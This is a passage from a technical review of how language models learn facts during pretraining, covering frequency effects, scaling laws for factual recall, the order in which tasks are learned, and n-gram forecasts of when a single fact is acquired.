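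Unlike in pretraining, the models in this experiment were already assistants, they trained on the same articles up to about ten times, and the training changed only a small set of added parameters. The amount of forgetting may also depend on the settings. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* reports updating models without catastrophic forgetting, after a search for the best learning rate for each model. But because loss and knowledge separated in this experiment, a developer can't assume that a checkpoint with a lower loss still has every fact that an earlier one had.

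### Why these correlations are not causal effects

Frequent facts appear in more wordings and more kinds of document than rare ones, and they often belong to relations that are easier to learn. So if a developer added 1,000 copies of one sentence about an obscure town, the model might learn that fact less well than one that already has 1,000 mentions.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that researchers test 100 frequent and 100 rare facts, some about capitals and some about people's mothers:

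| | Frequent facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 70% of 80 correct | 60% of 20 correct |
| Mothers | 30% of 20 correct | 20% of 80 correct |
| All | 62% correct | 28% correct |

The overall difference is 34 percentage points, but within each relation it is only 10. The rest comes from the fact that most of the frequent facts are capitals, which this model does better on at any frequency.

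Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied the standard correction for this problem:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Y is the model's answer, X is the frequency, Z is everything that affects both, and do(X) means someone sets the frequency instead of observing it. The sum runs over all values of Z. In the example, Z is the relation, and each relation makes up half of the facts. The formula therefore gives 50% for frequent facts and 40% for rare ones, which is the correct difference of 10 points.

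Elazar and colleagues studied whether 32 older models, which fill in a hidden word, name whatever appears most often with the subject even when the sentence asks for something else. For example, a model may complete "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". They estimated that appearing most often with the subject made an answer about 19 percentage points more likely in the basic version of BERT, but only 6 points in a version of RoBERTa that they trained themselves. Averaged over 25 copies of BERT, the effect ranged from almost zero for people's occupations to 58 points for the manufacturers of products, so a single figure for all relations would be badly wrong for both.

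The RoBERTa model's accuracy stayed around 22% for most of its 83 passes through the data, but after the thirtieth pass the model relied increasingly on exact sentences from the corpus. So a statistic's effect on the model's answers can change during training even when accuracy doesn't.

The correction works only if researchers have measured everything that belongs in Z, and no test can confirm that they have. Some factors are also too closely tied to frequency to separate from it. For example, hardly any real fact has 1,000 mentions in a single wording, so researchers have almost none to compare with equally frequent facts whose wording varies. Timing poses a similar problem because, as Banaei and colleagues point out, text from late in a run is both recent and learned at a low learning rate.

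Researchers could instead change the corpus. They could take several thousand obscure but real facts and, within each relation, randomly choose which get 10 extra mentions and which get 100. They could independently vary whether those mentions use one wording or ten, and whether they name the subject or call it "she" or "the town". Half the facts in each group could appear in a single kind of document and the other half in many kinds. The last mention would have to come at the same point in training for every fact that gets extra mentions, and a control group would get none.

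Such a design would separate the effect of repetition from the effects of wording, naming and context, and show whether these effects depend on each other. For example, the hundredth mention might help only if it is worded differently from the first. Researchers could start from a released checkpoint, as Chang, Park and colleagues did with invented facts, which would take much less compute than a full run. Real facts have an advantage because the model has already learned something about their subjects, as it would have in ordinary pretraining.

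Removing mentions of a fact from a corpus is harder than adding them. To test whether a model would still know a common fact if the corpus stated it only ten times, researchers would have to find and delete nearly all the other mentions, including those that say only "the team" instead of giving its name. Searching for names would miss many mentions, and the model could learn the fact from the ones that remain.

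## Forecasting how much a model will know and in what order it learns

Frequency tracks the average accuracy of large groups of facts well, although it is a poor guide to single answers. Researchers have published formulas that relate how much a model knows to its size and training data. Others have tested whether different models learn a list of tasks in the same order.

### Mutual information between a subject and its answer

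Counting the passages that mention both a subject and its answer can mislead when both names are very common. "Paris" and "Europe" appear together in millions of paragraphs partly because each appears in tens of millions. *Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with mutual information, which measures how much the presence of one name reveals about the presence of the other.

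Let P(s) be the share of paragraphs that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the answer, and P(s,o) the share that mention both. For each fact, they calculate

I = P(s,o) × log₂[P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

The ratio in brackets compares how often the names appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated. They take the logarithm of I and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 across all the facts, which gives a score called MI. The size-dependent version, SMI, is

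SMI = MI^(1 + 1/Φ)

where Φ is the number of parameters in billions. Because MI is at most 1, a larger exponent lowers the score, and small models have larger exponents. A fact with an MI of 0.5 gets an SMI of 0.27 in a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 0.47 in one with 13 billion.

The table applies this to four facts, using Jiang and colleagues' counts from a corpus of 2.3 billion paragraphs. The rescaling assumes that log₂ I ranges from −25 to −5.

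| Fact | Paragraphs with both names | log₂ of the ratio | log₂ I | SMI at 13 billion parameters | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC has its headquarters in Budapest | 172 | 10.4 | −20.3 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Liis Lemsalu is a citizen of Estonia | 160 | 10.3 | −20.4 | 0.20 | 57% |
| The capital of Ohio is Columbus | 1,210,957 | 6.0 | −8.3 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Paris is located in Europe | 3,761,610 | 2.8 | −7.8 | 0.85 | 4% |

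Jiang and colleagues present these cases to show that raw counts can fail and that it matters how specific the names are to each other. But SMI ranks the cases exactly as raw counts do, with the two facts the model knows worst at the top. The formula multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by P(s,o), which is over 20,000 times as large for Paris as for Csepel SC. The ratio alone puts all four in the right order. These cases show how far off SMI can be for a particular fact, but they don't show that the ratio would work better overall, because the team picked extreme cases. The Paris result is also partly due to the scoring, which gives a model no credit for correctly placing Paris in France.

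### What the fit measures

Jiang and colleagues tested 12,671 facts from 15 relations without giving the models documents to consult. They asked about each fact in 20 wordings and sampled 20 answers to each. For models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, SMI explained 84% to 86% of the variance in accuracy (R² of 0.841 to 0.859).

These figures describe groups of facts, because the team sorted facts into bins with similar scores and fitted a straight line to the bins' average accuracies. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual facts. A later version of the paper, which covers 24 models, also gives the error for single facts. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the mean squared error is 0.075, or a typical error of about 27 percentage points. This is large, given that even the largest model in the study averaged less than 20% accuracy.

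They also fitted a separate line for each model. Φ is constant within a model, so the size term changes the shape of the scale only slightly. In the later version, adding it raised R² for the same Pythia model from 0.853 to 0.856. The results support the use of mutual information but hardly test the size term. To forecast a new model's accuracy, a developer would still have to guess the slope and height of its line from existing models.

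The later version also changes the exponent to 1 + 1/log Φ. If Φ now counts individual parameters, the exponent is 1.04 for a model with 14 million parameters and 1.03 for one with 176 billion. The formula would then give both models almost the same score for every fact, although the larger one has learned far more facts.

Even for facts with the highest possible SMI, the largest model in each of four families was only 53% to 63% accurate. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence of an upper bound on what pretraining can teach. The wording of the questions could explain much of the shortfall, because a model can have learned a fact and still fail when the wording is odd. When they asked a 13-billion-parameter model about birthplaces, it was right 22% of the time after "was born and raised in" but only 2% of the time after "starting point was".

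### Model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula and fitted it to many models at once. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker looked up each reference. Each reference's score, from 0 to 1, depends on whether it exists, has the right details and fits the topic.

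They tested 38 models but based the main fit on 16 dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. These have 1 to 405 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The fitted law is

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in the OpenAlex catalogue, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For malaria prevention, with about 13,500 works, the law gives 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.36 for one with 70 billion and 0.64 for one with 405 billion. A tenfold increase in parameters raises the score as much as a 1,650-fold increase in the literature on the topic.

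The law explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Much of the remaining variance comes from differences between models of the same size, which the formula can't represent. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05. Within a single family, the law explains 74% to 94% of the variance, but each family has only three to six models, and a line through three points usually fits well.

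OpenAlex counts are also only a stand-in for the training data, which the team couldn't inspect. Still, the correlation with frequency was positive in 37 of the 38 models. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The law is less reliable outside the range of the data. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.9 on rural dropout prevention, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are more than 80 times the size of the largest dense model tested.

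### The threshold behind the law

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with an argument about interference between facts:

1. A model has far more facts to store than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap. With N directions, two randomly chosen ones typically overlap by about 1/√N, or 0.01 when N is 10,000.
2. A fact that appears f times in training leaves a signal of strength f^b. The model recalls the fact if this signal exceeds the interference, so if f^b > 1/√N.
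3. Within a topic, frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to S^δ × k^(−a). The exponent δ is below 1 because new papers partly report new facts instead of repeating old ones.
4. The number of directions grows with model size as P^g.

Substituting the last two into the threshold and solving for k gives the rank of the rarest fact that the model can recall. The share of facts recalled, Q, is therefore proportional to

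P^(g/(2ab)) × S^(δ/a)

This expression can exceed 1, which a share can't, so they multiply its logarithm by another constant, h, and pass the result through σ. The 1.48 in the fitted law then stands for h × g/(2ab), and the 0.46 for h × δ/a.

The fit provides only these two numbers, and they depend on five unknowns. Smith and colleagues estimate a separately, at 1.23, from how often OpenAlex works mention different concepts, which leaves four. Dividing one coefficient by the other removes a and h and shows that g/(2bδ) is about 3.2, but g, b and δ can still trade off against each other. With g = 1, for example, these two settings fit the data equally well:

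- b = 1 and δ = 0.155. New papers mostly report new facts, and a fact's signal grows in proportion to its frequency.
- b = 0.31 and δ = 0.5. New papers repeat old facts more often, but repetition strengthens the signal less.

Smith and colleagues compare the slopes for three of the families with a reference value that assumes g = b = 1. From this comparison, they suggest that models may use about half their parameters for things other than facts. The data can't support this interpretation, because other values of g and b would change the reference value.

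The theory and the experiment also measure different things. Q is the share of all facts on a topic that a model can recall, but in the experiment the models could give any ten references and probably gave the ones they recalled best. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean a model can recall 80% of the literature.

### From facts back to model size

If model size predicts how many rare facts a model knows, we should be able to estimate a model's size from that number. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this for commercial models whose developers don't disclose their size. The reasoning is that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, so it has to store it. Even if a model can tell that an obscure university was founded between 1500 and 2025, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments suggest that models store about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per parameter.

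Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² of 0.91). When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from a fit to the others, the estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of models. The 90% prediction interval extends about a factor of three in each direction.

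This fit is the best evidence here that totals are predictable, because it is the only one tested on models left out of the calibration. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, so a calibration on last year's models may still work for this year's. But Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours a regular result. Unfiltered facts would probably follow model size less closely.

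Li and, separately, Smith and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In both studies, the total number of parameters seems to matter more for factual knowledge than the number used for each token. A developer planning such a model should therefore use the total in the formula.

### Applying the laws to a half-trained model

All of these laws describe finished models and omit training time, so a developer has to add it to estimate how much knowledge a checkpoint contains halfway through a run.

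SMI can't distinguish checkpoints if the corpus is well shuffled, because it uses the share of paragraphs that mention each name, and this share is about the same after 10% of the run as at the end. The developer could use counts up to the checkpoint instead, but would then need to refit the relationship with accuracy.

In Smith and colleagues' law, halving the training time has a different effect from halving the number of works on each topic. More training on a shuffled corpus raises the frequency of every fact in proportion to time, while more works on a topic raise it only as S^δ. The derivation therefore gives time a coefficient of 0.46/δ, and the fit can't identify δ. The two settings above give the same predictions for finished models, but for a topic on which the finished model will score 0.50, the first gives 0.29 at the halfway point and the second gives 0.43.

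An exponent measured in another experiment could determine δ. In the derivation, the lowest frequency at which a model can learn an item falls as P^(−g/(2b)), and Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1.15 for invented biographies. That value would make δ about 0.36 and the halfway score 0.40. However, their models were small and their biographies very uniform, so the exponent may not apply to scholarly references.

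Even with the right δ, the forecast would assume that the checkpoint recalls facts as well as a finished model that has seen them the same number of times. Early in a run, the model may not have developed the circuit for recalling facts. Later, a high learning rate may keep erasing what it has learned. Gottesman and colleagues' model learned the most facts in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. A developer could avoid some of these assumptions by calibrating the forecast on checkpoints from an earlier run with a similar schedule.

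### Do models learn tasks in the same order?

Forecasting the order in which a model learns takes less calibration than forecasting how much it will know. Liu and colleagues dated acquisition on 91 small tasks as part of testing what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that models learn skills in a stable order, with combined skills coming after their parts. Fifty-three of the tasks are simple, such as turning "run" into "running". The other 38, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", chain simple tasks together.

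The team tested about 20 checkpoints per model, covering at most the first trillion tokens of each run. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 families. When a task counted as learned at 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to letters and words, then translation, with multi-step arithmetic and the harder combinations near the end.

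Models learned in a similar order even when their training data differed. The learning orders of two LLM360 models, one trained mostly on natural language and the other with a lot of code, had a correlation of 0.87. Size seems to matter more than family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's learning order had a correlation of 0.92 with that of a similarly sized Pythia model, but only 0.72 with that of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Earlier models of about the same size are therefore probably a better basis for a forecast, even if they come from another family.

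Part of the agreement comes from tasks that no model learns. Twelve of the combined tasks end with writing a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on these throughout training. Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks a model never acquires as tied for last. If two models fail the same 12 tasks and acquire the other 79 in unrelated orders, their correlation is 0.34, and with 30 shared failures it would be 0.69. Models probably still acquire the tasks they learn in similar orders, but the orders are less similar than the observed correlation of 0.81 implies.

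Under relative thresholds, set at a fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5, and between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B it was only 0.08. Weak models passing these thresholds early may explain only part of the drop, because a fixed threshold also mixes timing with difficulty. If models end up at 82% on a task, they will reach 80% late even if they started to improve early. Much of the agreement between models may therefore reflect which tasks are hard, and a forecast of the order should specify its threshold.

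The order is very coarse for facts because only two of the 91 tasks test facts about the world (capitals and currencies), and each has a single acquisition date for its whole list. A developer could use this order to predict that a model will learn plurals before capitals, but not that it will learn Australia's capital before Kyrgyzstan's.

### Combined tasks that come too early

The hypothesis also implies that a model shouldn't pass a combined task before it passes the parts. This prediction failed in 22 of 76 cases. The combined task came before one of its parts in 19 of them and before both in three. The prediction is still better than chance, since a random order would put the combined task last of the three only a third of the time. But ties count as successes, and they are common with so few checkpoints.

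The three strongest violations all involve finding a first letter, and the task design may explain them. The simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the combined tasks use a single word, so the simple task can be harder than the combined ones. Answering with one letter is also easier than writing a full translation. A developer who wants to forecast from prerequisites would need to check that the model uses them, because a task's description doesn't show this.

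### Filling in a missing learning curve

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of 26 combined tasks from those of other tasks. They first represented each task by a list of numbers taken from inside the model as it was about to answer, averaged over prompts that it answered correctly. They then measured how similar these representations were. The predicted accuracy of a held-out task c at step t is

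â(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + … + wₙaₙ(t)

where a₁(t) to aₙ(t) are the accuracies of the other tasks at the same step. The weights w depend on how similar the representations are and stay the same throughout the run.

The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. For OLMo 2 7B, R² was 0.99 for translating French into English capitals but only 0.51 for translating English into French capitals.

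R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve can score well even if it has the right shape but the wrong height. When the team predicted combined tasks from simple tasks alone, R² for OLMo 2 13B rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. The average error is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether accuracy will be 50% or 75%.

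This method doesn't forecast later steps, because estimating a task's accuracy at step 100,000 requires the accuracy of the other tasks at step 100,000, which a developer can't measure until the run gets there. It also averages representations only from correct answers, so there are none to average if the model can't do the task yet. The method could save some testing on existing checkpoints, but to predict accuracy at step 100,000, a developer at step 50,000 would first need a separate forecast for all the other tasks.

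## Forecasting when an individual fact is learned

Forecasts of totals and of learning order don't show when a model will learn a particular fact, such as that Canberra is Australia's capital. Picozzi ran the most direct test so far of whether corpus counts can predict this before training starts, using only counts of single tokens, pairs and triples. The predictions were typically off by a little under a factor of two. For the largest model tested, predicting the same point in training for every fact worked almost as well.

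### What the counts favor

The date to forecast is the step after which the model's margin between the right answer and one chosen wrong answer stays above a fixed threshold. The forecast starts from the corpus n-gram margin, which measures how strongly n-gram counts favor the right answer over the wrong one. A simple version is

m = ln(count of the n-gram ending in the right answer / count of the n-gram ending in the wrong answer)

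where both n-grams begin with the last n − 1 tokens of the prompt. The counts below are invented for the prompt "The capital of Australia is", with "Sydney" as the wrong answer.

| Level | Right answer | Wrong answer | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | "Canberra": 40,000 | "Sydney": 400,000 | −2.30 |
| Bigram | "is Canberra": 600 | "is Sydney": 1,800 | −1.10 |
| Trigram | "Australia is Canberra": 240 | "Australia is Sydney": 40 | +1.79 |

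Sydney is more common than Canberra, both overall and after "is", so the first two margins favor Sydney. Only the trigram counts favor Canberra. A model that learns simple statistics first should therefore assign Sydney the higher probability for a while and then switch to Canberra.

Even the trigram leaves out the word "capital". The prompt "The largest city in Australia is" ends in the same two words, so it has the same trigram counts, which favor the wrong city for that prompt. Okada and colleagues' prompts for Tokyo and the Eiffel Tower both end in "city of", so the trigram counts for those prompts leave out both Japan and the tower.

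### Shifting weight from short to long n-grams

Picozzi combines the three margins into a prediction of the model's own margin at each checkpoint. In simplified form,

M(t) = w₁(t)m₁ + w₂(t)m₂ + w₃(t)m₃

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the unigram, bigram and trigram margins. The weights are the same for every fact but change during training. In the fits for the 70- and 160-million-parameter Pythia models, weight moved from unigrams to longer n-grams, and by the last checkpoints the trigram weight was 2.7 to 4.9 times the unigram weight. This matches the order in which other researchers found that models come to resemble unigram, bigram and longer n-gram predictions.

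With invented weights that follow this pattern, the prediction for Canberra is:

| Step | Unigram weight | Bigram weight | Trigram weight | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.49 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.82 |
| 16,000 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.24 |
| 64,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.53 |

If the threshold is 0.5 nats, the predicted margin crosses it at about step 55,000, assuming the margin changes linearly with the logarithm of the step between the last two rows.

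The predicted date is very sensitive to the counts because the margin rises so slowly. If "Australia is Canberra" appeared 300 times instead of 240, a 25% increase, the forecast would move to about step 25,000, less than half the original time.

In this simple version, the margin is also a ratio, so it doesn't depend on how common the fact is. Counts of 24,000 and 4,000 would give the same trigram margin as 240 and 40, although a model has far more chances to learn the more common fact. Adding frequency might improve the predictor.

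### How accurate the dates are

Picozzi fitted the weights on one set of facts and then applied them, without refitting, to new facts whose prompts didn't appear in the first set. The new set had 180 facts for the two smaller models and 300 for the 410-million-parameter model.

| | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in the margins (R²) | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.775 |
| Agreement on whether a fact is acquired | 79% | 85% | 81% |
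| Median timing error, in doublings | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Error when every fact gets the same date | 1.04 | 2.20 | 0.98 |
| Error when the facts' labels are shuffled | 2.02 | 2.56 | 2.34 |

The median error is 0.96 doublings, or a factor of 1.95. If the forecast is that a model will learn a fact at step 10,000, an error of that size means the model actually learned it at about step 5,000 or 20,000. About half of the facts have larger errors.

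The fairest baseline for the n-gram predictor is one that predicts the same learning date for every fact. The predictor is clearly better for the 160-million-parameter model, where the baseline is typically off by a factor of 4.6. For the 70-million-parameter model, the predictor reduces the typical error from a factor of 2.1 to 1.7. For the largest model, the error falls only from 1.97 to 1.95, which is too small a difference to matter in practice.

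It isn't clear why the constant date does so badly at 160 million parameters. The true dates may have been more spread out at that size, or the chosen date may have been a poor fit for the new facts. Beating the shuffled labels is easier, because shuffling assigns a wide range of dates to the wrong facts.

The predictor can have a high R² for the largest model and still predict timing poorly. R² measures how much of the variation in margins the predictor explains, and much of that variation may come from facts whose margins are strongly positive or negative for most of training. The acquisition date depends on when a margin crosses one particular value. The 81% agreement on whether a fact is acquired is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the model acquired 80% of the facts, always predicting "acquired" would be right 80% of the time.

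Part of the timing error may come from the measured dates. The margin comparison uses 15 checkpoints, which would be about 1.2 doublings apart if they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from step 1 to step 143,000. Its margins are averages over nine or ten runs with different random seeds. A developer usually has only one run, and margins from a single run would be noisier.

Each model size also had its own weights, so the experiment tests forecasts for new facts in a kind of model the forecaster has already trained. It doesn't test whether weights from a small model work for a larger one.

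### Evidence in longer contexts

Longer word sequences are also rarer in real text, so Picozzi used artificial languages to separate the effect of length from that of rarity.

In the first experiment, a transformer learned 225 invented facts whose evidence appeared at one of five depths. Below a fact's assigned depth, the statistics of the language favored neither answer, and at that depth all the evidence appeared at once. For a shallow fact, for example, the word after "zup" might usually be "red" rather than "blue". For a deep fact, "red" and "blue" would follow "zup" equally often, and only a combination of earlier words would determine which one comes next. Matched runs placed the same facts at different depths, with identical starting weights and the same sequence of batches.

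The models took about 4.3 times as many steps to learn the first 10–20% of the deepest facts as the first 10–20% of the shallowest (95% interval 3.5 to 5.3). This compares only the facts learned earliest in each group, so the ratio for a typical fact could be different.

Greater depth delayed when the margins settled in favor of the right answer, but not when they began to move. A moving margin is therefore a poor sign that a model is about to learn a fact, because it may be moving the wrong way.

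The second experiment used small versions of three transformer designs and two new languages. In one language, the deep evidence was a reference back to a distant token. In the other, it was the parity of four cues, meaning whether an odd or even number of them were present, so three of the cues alone would reveal nothing. Each fact was shallow in one run and deep in its partner. Across 96 runs, deep facts took longer in every combination:

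| Design | Distant reference | Parity of four cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.0 times as long | 2.3 times as long |
| GPT-NeoX | 2.0 times as long | 2.5 times as long |
| Llama | 1.8 times as long | 2.9 times as long |

These factors are averages over matched facts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4.3. Control comparisons with unchanged depth or random labels showed no detectable delay.

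The models saw deep and shallow facts equally often, in sequences of the same length. A forecaster who only counted exposures would have predicted that the models would learn both at the same time. This is good evidence that simplicity affects learning time separately from frequency, which theory alone couldn't establish. So far, the evidence comes only from small models and artificial languages.

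The delay is a property of the networks tested, not a mathematical necessity. Picozzi proves this with a simple model in which learning time equals the change required divided by the speed of change. In this model, a learner that changed faster on deep evidence than on shallow evidence would learn the deep fact first.

The two effects can be combined in one formula:

log₂(acquisition step) ≈ date implied by the n-gram margin + delay for depth

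Fits of this form explain 72–83% of the variance between individual facts. But the delay also depends on the size of the margin, so a developer can't simply multiply every forecast for a deep fact by the same number. For real facts, the evidence on depth is only observational.

### Matching models by loss instead of step

A developer who has calibrated a forecast on a small model can transfer it to a larger one by comparing the two models at the same held-out loss. This works better than comparing them at the same training step, because larger models usually learn more per step.

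Picozzi counted how many of 300 facts the Pythia models had acquired at each of 20 checkpoints and measured their loss on a fixed sample of 50,000 tokens from Wikipedia. At equal loss, the totals for the 70- and 160-million-parameter models typically differed by 2.1 facts. The difference was about three times as large after the same number of training steps.

Suppose the smaller model reaches a loss of 4.0 at step 16,000, when it has acquired 150 facts, and the larger one reaches the same loss at step 6,000. Matching by loss predicts that the larger model will have about 150 facts at step 6,000, whereas matching by step predicts that it won't have them until step 16,000, which is much too late.

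Matching models by loss probably works better than matching them by step because loss measures how much of the text's statistical structure a model has learned. How much a model has learned by a given step also depends on its size, batch size and learning rate. Two models with equal loss should rely on short and long n-grams to a similar extent, so roughly the same predictor weights should apply to both. In support of this, the gap between the two models' predictor curves was 0.130 when matched by loss and 0.413 when matched by step.

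To convert a loss back to a training step, the developer also has to forecast the loss curve. If the loss falls as t^(−0.095), the rate from an influential early study, a 1% error in the predicted loss shifts the step by about 11%, and a 5% error shifts it by about 67%. Since the overall loss falls smoothly, this conversion may add less error than the n-gram predictor does.

Matching by loss is much less reliable for a single fact. In the Pythia models that Okada and colleagues examined, "Tokyo" first reached the top rank two doublings later in the 160-million-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one. The larger model presumably had the lower loss at each step, so matching by loss would have predicted the opposite order. Such errors can cancel in a total. The comparison of totals covers only one pair of small models, and because it is descriptive, it doesn't show that lower loss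 causes a model to acquire facts.

### Whether the corpus contains the answer

The n-gram predictor works only if short word sequences contain the evidence for a fact. Many facts appear in sentences where the subject and answer are far apart, so developers need another way to find them. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) finds such facts in the training data of nanochat, a family of small open models trained on 97 million educational web documents.

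For each question, they retrieved the 100 best matches from a keyword search and kept the documents that contained the answer string. They then used a language model to check whether the passage, with up to 256 words on either side of the answer, answered the question. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

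| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 3,610 | 10,570 |
| Answer string found | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Passage answers the question | 66.2% | 70.9% |

For about one in ten questions with a matching string, no passage answered the question. For a question about who won a women's basketball championship, the right answer, "South Carolina", matched a sentence about another team's loss to South Carolina. A simple string search would count this match as evidence for the fact.

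Even when the corpus contained the answer, the models with 1.9 to 2.2 billion parameters answered only 20–25% of Natural Questions correctly without a passage in the prompt. One of the 1.9-billion-parameter models answered only 0.8% correctly when the corpus lacked the answer. Weighting its two scores by the number of questions in each group gives an overall accuracy of about 13%. Learning that the corpus lacks an answer is therefore much more informative than learning that it contains one, because the model's estimated chance of answering correctly falls from 13% to 0.8% in the first case and rises only to 20% in the second.

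Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five, except in the models with 561 million parameters. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models are too small to memorize the answers. They may instead be bad at answering questions, since they answered only 2–3% of the Natural Questions correctly even with the relevant passage in the prompt, compared with less than 1% without it. If so, their scores are a poor measure of what they have stored. The larger models answered only about half of the questions correctly with the passage, so their scores without it probably also understate what they know.

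The document counts are also limited because the search returns at most 100 documents per question. It can't distinguish an answer with 100 supporting documents from one with 10,000, and it can miss an answer that appears only in lower-ranked documents. The results also concern finished models, so they don't show when a model learned anything. However, Gu and colleagues record where each supporting document is in the corpus. With the data order, a developer could convert these locations into training steps and count only the documents used in training before a given checkpoint.

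### Forecasting one fact at one checkpoint

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for this, but a developer could combine the pieces as follows:

1. Choose a prompt, a wrong answer, a threshold and a rule for when the fact counts as acquired. The rule alone can outweigh all the other errors. For "Tokyo" in the 70-million-parameter model, requiring the answer to keep the top rank instead of just reaching it moves the date by about 2.8 doublings or more.
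2. Find passages that state the fact, and check that they do, since string searches include false matches and miss indirect mentions. The developer should also check how far the answer is from the words that determine it, because evidence outside the trigram doesn't affect the forecast and probably delays learning.
3. Calculate the unigram, bigram and trigram margins. If an n-gram appears only a few times, one extra occurrence can move the date a long way, and if it never appears, the simple formula gives no usable number.
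4. Fit the weights on other facts in an earlier model, preferably one of similar size with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Even with the same model size, the median error in Picozzi's test was 0.77 to 0.96 doublings. Different training data or another optimizer could make it larger.
5. Match the earlier model to the new one by held-out loss, using the same held-out text, then convert the loss to a step. This adds the error of the loss forecast, as well as any difference between the models in how they learn this particular fact.
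6. Convert the predicted date into a probability for the checkpoint.

For the last step, suppose the predicted date is step 10,000 and the median error is 0.96 doublings. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, their standard deviation is about 1.4 doublings. The last column also assumes an 81% chance that the model learns the fact at all, a figure taken from the agreement result for the 410-million-parameter model.

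| Checkpoint | Chance of acquisition by then, if it ever happens | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 24% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 41% |
| 20,000 | 76% | 61% |
| 40,000 | 92% | 75% |
| 80,000 | 98% | 80% |

These probabilities are optimistic because they leave out the errors from steps 2 and 5. Even so, a range with a 90% chance of containing the date when the model learns the fact, if it ever does, runs from about training step 2,000 to training step 51,000. Picozzi suggests using forecasts to schedule expensive tests near when a model is likely to learn a fact. With a range this wide, the developer would have to test over about a third of a Pythia run.

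Acquisition here means only that the model ranks the right answer above one particular wrong answer. A developer who needs the model to produce the right answer would have to calibrate on that stricter test. Models can also lose facts, so the fact could disappear after the last checkpoint used for calibration.

If the checkpoint already exists, testing it on the fact takes less effort and is more accurate than forecasting. The test may also improve forecasts for later checkpoints. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on codes for medical terms. The model needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn codes that it had produced at least once in 50 sampled answers before fine-tuning, compared with 11.4 passes for the others. In pretraining, a developer could similarly sample answers from an early checkpoint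 and predict earlier learning for facts that the model sometimes gets right.
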